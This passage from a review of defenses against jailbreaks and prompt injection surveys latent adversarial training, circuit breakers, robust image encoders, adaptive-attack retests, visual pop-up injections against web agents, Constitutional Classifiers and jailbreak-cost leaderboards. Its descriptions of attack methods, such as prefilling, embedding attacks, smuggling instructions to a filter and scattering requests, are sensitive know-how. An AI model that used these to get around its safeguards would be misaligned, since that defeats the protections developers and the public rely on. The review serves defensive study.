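$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\bigr)$$

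The defender then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the refusal y despite the perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\; L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\bigr)$$

The loss L is low when the answer is likely. As in adversarial training on images, training alternates between finding δ* by projected gradient descent and updating the weights. Without the norm bound ε, the perturbation could overwrite the prompt completely, leaving no information that would identify the request as harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own bound, at the positions of the prompt but not the answer. For Llama 3, they also penalized changes in the model's predictions on harmless conversations.

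Their test on Llama 3 8B included prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The first four rows of the table show attack success rates and the last shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, all in percent.

| | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
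| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Plain refusal training cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 13.5%. Adding adversarial training halved the remaining rate, but it took nine times as much computation as refusal training and lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. It made the clearest difference against PAIR, which had become more successful after refusal training alone.

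The Llama 3 run combined latent perturbations with the embedding perturbations of Xhonneux and colleagues, so it doesn't show how much the latent perturbations contributed. On Llama 2, embedding perturbations alone reduced the success of prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that the language model they used as a judge may have counted many failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower. But they still found prompts by hand that broke the Llama 3 model.

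Later work makes the perturbation more specific. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and takes the average difference as a "refusal feature". Many jailbreaks seem to work by weakening this feature, so that the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. During training, the method subtracts the feature's most stable components from the activations of harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. This can make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a small classifier detects such requests during use and shifts their activations back toward those of ordinary requests.

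### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training still depends on simulating attacks. Zou and colleagues proposed a method called circuit breaking that instead disrupts the model as it produces a harmful answer. Whatever prompt an attacker uses, the model has to pass through certain internal states to write instructions for a weapon. If training makes those states useless for continuing the answer, the attack should fail even if nobody foresaw it.

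The method needs two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text, and the retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. If a model has already been trained to refuse, a harmful request may trigger a refusal instead of the states that the method is supposed to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from part of the circuit breaker set and kept only the harmful answers. For Llama 3, they also added examples of refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing plain harmful requests.

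A frozen copy of the original model serves as the reference. Let h be its activations on a harmful text and h′ those of the model in training, and let r and r′ be the corresponding activations on a text from the retain set. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{h'\cdot h}{\|h'\|\,\|h\|}\right),\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\|r'-r\|_2$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Minimizing the rerouting loss turns the harmful activations away from their original direction until they are perpendicular to it. Clipping at zero stops the training from turning them further. The retain loss keeps the other activations where they were. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and shifts gradually until the two losses count equally. When the circuit breaker takes effect, the model typically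 breaks off into incoherent text instead of giving a polite refusal.

On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten tests, one of which used plain harmful requests. Prefilling and two attacks on the model's internal numbers account for much of the difference, since each succeeded more than 80% of the time against the original model. Over the other seven tests, the average fell from 17.8% to 2.4%. Scores on standard ability tests dropped by less than 1%, but these tests don't measure refusals, and the model refused 6.2% of a sample of real user requests, up from 2.2%. Protection depended on how closely the harmful topics in the training data matched those in the test. Zou and colleagues considered only conversations with a single request.

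They also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a small classifier, or probe, to read its activations and stop the answer when they look harmful. With thresholds set to give about as many false positives as the circuit breaker, the better probe cut average attack success on Llama 3 from 32.6% to 6.8% across five tests, compared with 3.1% for circuit breaking. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

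In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) showed that embedding attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the two published circuit-breaker models, for which Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6%. These attacks require access to the model's weights, so they matter mainly for open models, and they also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. The retest did not establish how well circuit breakers resist attackers who can only enter text, which stronger tests examined in October 2025.

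### Protecting the image input

Circuit breakers act on the harmful answer, so they can also protect a model attacked through an image. Zou and colleagues applied them to LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that takes images and text, and attacked it with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent. The attacker had the weights and could change each pixel by up to 32/255, four times the usual bound. The protected model complied with 84% fewer harmful requests than the original, and its scores on two image-understanding tests stayed within 0.5% of the original's.

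Like refusal training, circuit breakers don't help when an altered picture makes the model misperceive what it shows. Preventing that requires a more robust vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pictures into embeddings. Many open models use CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned it with a method called FARE, which minimizes

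$$L(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here φ_orig is the original encoder, φ the new one, x a picture and z an altered version of it. The new encoder learns to give every altered picture nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean picture. This training needs no labels, and because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, the new encoder can replace CLIP in a finished model without retraining the rest. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

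In LLaVA, this stopped attacks that make the model output a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as false financial advice. With changes of up to 4/255, the attacker succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder and in none against the one trained with that bound. Attacks that only aim to spoil the answer still did a lot of damage. Under these attacks, the average score on two captioning and two question-answering tests was 1.0 with the original encoder and 26.3 with the robust one. On clean pictures, the original scored 76.2 and the robust one 65.0. Training with a bound of 2/255 lowered the clean score less, to 71.1, but the score under the 4/255 attack was only 20.1.

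A robust image encoder can remove the advantage a jailbreaker gains by altering a picture, but it doesn't improve the model's refusals. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, the original LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests, and the version with the robust encoder complied with 15. Without an attack, the original complied with 12 and the robust version with 13. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because stronger image jailbreaks might succeed more often.

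FARE keeps the new embeddings close to CLIP's, which limits how robust they can become. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) instead trained LLaVA to work with encoders that had been adversarially trained on web-scale image collections. On two captioning tests and one that requires reading text in pictures, the average score under a 4/255 attack rose to 43.3, from 21.1 with FARE. The average on clean pictures was 66.6, lower than FARE's 72.9 and the original CLIP's 85.5. Reading text suffered most, with accuracy on clean pictures falling from 44.1% with CLIP to 24.3%.

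Improvements within FARE's constraint have been smaller. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports gains over FARE of 1.8 points on captioning and 1.4 on question answering under an 8/255 attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, report average gains of 28 and 11.7 points over replacement encoders when they train the language model together with an encoder that was robust from the start. Adversarial training of the combined model added another 1.9 and 4.3 points. The encoder has to be robust first, because the same training made a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder worse both with and without an attack.

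Malik and colleagues also found a defense for models with ordinary encoders that needs much less computation. Applying strong random transformations to the image before it reaches the model raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. Athalye and colleagues broke earlier image defenses of this kind, so this one may fail against an attacker who knows about the transformations.

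## Tests by attackers who adapt, and layered screening, from late 2024

Most defenses aim to block every kind of harmful request. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (AdvML-Frontiers workshop, 2024), Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried the easier task of stopping a model from helping users build a bomb while leaving its other behavior unchanged. An answer counted as harmful only if it gave usable technical details well beyond what Wikipedia offers. The attacker knew the prompts given to the model and any filter, and could see the probabilities of likely next tokens, but did not have the weights.

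Every defense failed against at least one attack. Five of seven commercial models with ordinary refusal training resisted all 321 known jailbreaks, and PAIR succeeded in at most about 2% of attempts against any of the seven. But all seven models helped with hand-written questions about one type of bomb, in 20 to 100% of attempts. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to refuse thousands of known attacks cut the success rate of known jailbreaks and PAIR to zero, but the hand-written questions still worked in 10 to 60% of attempts.

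Filters did no better. Wang and colleagues tested five language models that block a chat model's answer if it looks harmful; some read the question as well as the answer. The strongest, based on GPT-4o, caught nearly all harmful answers until an attacker made the chat model include instructions to the filter in its answer. To stop that attack, the filter would have had to block every harmless request too. The team took the failure of the most capable of the five models as a sign that greater ability brings new weaknesses.

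The team's own filter worked through a checklist for each conversation. Thousands of automated attacks failed against it. Visitors to a public website made over 3,000 attempts, six of which succeeded, and the team used those six to improve the filter. But one of the 321 known jailbreaks still broke it consistently. People judged the answers in these tests because, with an automatic grader, a filter that reused the same grader would get a perfect score by definition.

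### Twelve defenses retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defense, used plenty of computation, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly broken thirteen image defenses in 2020.

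Attacks on circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind a harmful answer, had a 100% success rate on HarmBench. Schwinn and Geisler had needed the model's weights to break this defense, but this attack worked through text. Only 2% of attacks in a static test had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore prompt injections, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, still let 71% of them through.

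Keeping MELON's design secret gave limited protection. This defense detects prompt injections by running the model a second time with a different request and comparing the actions from the two runs. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked.

Human attackers did better than automated ones. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every case in a selected set. An automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the same set. In work on images, by contrast, simple programs find attacks that no person could.

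Nasr and colleagues conclude that low attack success rates on a fixed list of attacks are weak evidence that a defense is robust, and that defenses with such results are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Developers should try as hard as they can to break their own defense, explain it fully to human testers, and make it easy for outsiders to attack. Even if nobody breaks the defense, that doesn't prove it is robust.

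Despite the retest results, Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited", because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Combining several filters did not stop the adaptive attacks. But the researchers tested only whether an attacker with ample resources could break each defense, not how much effort it took.

### Guarding a string and guarding a meaning

One defense did hold against an adaptive attacker in April 2026. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access code, into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters turned off. A second copy of the model tried to extract them, revising its attacks over up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each. The team calls this prompt injection, though the attacker is the user. Most of the team works for Swept AI,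 which sells this kind of security testing.

Every defense that relied on the model to protect the secrets broke within 277 rounds, although none fully broke in the first 25. The only defense that held was a check in ordinary application code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact text. If the model had encoded a secret, the filter would have let the answer through and the scoring would have missed the leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar circularity by using human judges. A combination of the other defenses, without the output check, leaked something in only 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the scores were too low for any of these leaks to contain a whole secret in plain text.

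Still, a secret string is much easier to guard than information that can be worded in many ways. The application can compare its output with the exact characters it has to keep back, and no prompt can override that comparison. Developers can also keep the secret out of the prompt altogether. Instructions for making a weapon have no fixed wording, so a text comparison can't catch them, and the filter has to be another language model, which an attacker can fool.

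Web agents, which click and type on websites for a user, face a similar difficulty with images. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents with pop-ups that looked like ordinary sign-in or permission notices but led to an attacker's page or file. The screenshot did not show the link's address, so a defense that used only the screenshot could not check it. They tested agents that worked from screenshots alone and agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

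In this November 2026 test, adaptive attacks got both types of agent to complete the harmful action in about 92% of runs, averaged over all the defenses. This average is a poor measure of how much adaptation helped, because fixed attacks already succeeded in 89 to 92% of runs with no defense, and most defenses barely reduced that rate. Adaptation made a clear difference where a defense had worked against fixed attacks. SnapGuard, which looks for signs of an injection in the screenshot, had cut the success of fixed attacks to 16% for one type of agent and 24% for the other, but success rose to 81% and 78% when the attacker could try up to ten versions of each page.

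Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped all the fixed attacks, but it raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. The main tests used a small open model with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well leading companies' agents would resist the attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

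Anthropic has tried to filter by meaning in a narrow domain, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. They argue that an occasional leak would help people without expertise much less than a reliable method would, because making such a weapon takes many steps and these people can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

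The "constitution" is a plain-language list of rules about which content is permitted and which is forbidden. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Programs then translate and paraphrase these examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and the team trains two classifiers on the results. One screens the user's input. The other screens the answer as the model writes it, estimates at each token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate passes a threshold. Developers can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples.

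Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But this version also refused many harmless requests. A later version, which was not part of this human test, was designed to block chemical-weapons information. It raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

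Further testing found weaknesses in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers scattered a request among harmless text, or had the model write answers that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. Such tricks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The gap between these two results suggests that attackers could find other tricks that reduce accuracy less.

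The successor therefore screens the answer together with the question. In tests with eight questions, the team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got at least six answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against a rebuilt version of the older system, and four of them worked on all eight questions. They found two in 226,000 attempts against the new classifier, and one of the two worked on all eight. But the new classifier took 50% more computation.

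To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic first. It passes about 10% to the stronger classifier, which determines whether to block it. Because a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, the first classifier can use a low threshold for flagging traffic. Together with other efficiency gains, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4. No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for this two-stage version, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

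The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe on the chat model's activations, like those Zou and colleagues had compared with circuit breakers. The probe multiplies these activations by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each token. Training averages the scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. The labels pose a further problem, because they apply to whole conversations, and a harmful conversation may begin with harmless text. The training loss is

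$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\bigr),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, and σ turns it into a probability of harm. The label y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favors high scores. A token with a score of −4 gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one with a score of 4. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even if the conversation later turns harmful. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalizes it heavily.

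Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores then determines the outcome.

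In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, compared with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The new design explains only part of the drop, since the rebuilt older system refused just 0.073%. The new system used 3.5% as much computation for screening as the rebuilt one.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. At the rate for the rebuilt older system, that many attempts would have turned up about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so the improvement could partly be luck. The experts who broke the two-stage version worked outside the bounty program, so a clean result inside the program doesn't rule out a similar break.

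### Robustness as a price

Even if determined experts can break layered defenses, testers can measure how much effort that takes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this for the nonprofit FAR.AI in June and July 2026 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an expert chose. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, or cyberattacks.

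The table shows how many universal jailbreaks they found for each company's latest model, and the estimated cost of finding one by random search with FAR.AI's tools.

| Model | Random combinations | Expert's combinations | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
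| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, the cost in the cyberattack domain alone was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit for models on which the search found nothing. A universal jailbreak may not exist at that price, and another method might find one for less.

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which query the model repeatedly and adjust to its responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The results for Claude and GPT thus come from the kind of static test that Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on. The failures of Grok and Gemini are stronger evidence, since an attacker who adapts can also use every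 fixed attack. The automatic grader missed about 24% of successful attacks in a sample that people checked, so the counts may be too low. The team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard, under which models should resist readily available fixed attacks in these areas. Other companies already use defenses that stop such attacks, including filters, probes and monitoring of a model's reasoning, so a developer whose model fails could have done better with known methods. Passing the standard doesn't certify that a model is secure.

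Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic made the model available again on July 1, after addressing the problem. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later and found nothing.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against models released in the autumn of 2026. Against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of attempts involving chemical weapons and 2.9% of those involving biological weapons succeeded. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of at least one success with chemical weapons against Astra, and about 12 against Neon. One success is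 much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines a model's refusals under common attacks with its answers to harmless requests. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and its ease of use.

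### Adequate security or only a delay

Defenses may not have to stop every attack, as long as a universal jailbreak takes more skill, time and money than most would-be attackers have. Locks and safes also only make a break-in slower and more expensive. Sharma and colleagues worry most about people without expertise, who would need reliable help with many steps. Few of them could run the kind of search that broke Anthropic's two-stage system, and a long search gives the developer more chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

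The opposing view is that making attacks expensive only delays them. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after GPT-5's release, reported that universal jailbreaks had worked against every frontier model his team tested, though they had become much harder to find. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense that a cluster of ordinary chips can break in a day lacks the kind of security that cryptography provides. An organized group could afford $14,000, and once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

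The value of a delay depends on how the developer uses it. Anthropic fixed the known Fable 5 jailbreak within about three weeks, but only after someone had reported it. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret could go on using it. Attackers can also switch to a cheaper target, paying $58 instead of $14,000, if that model is capable enough for their purpose.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable.
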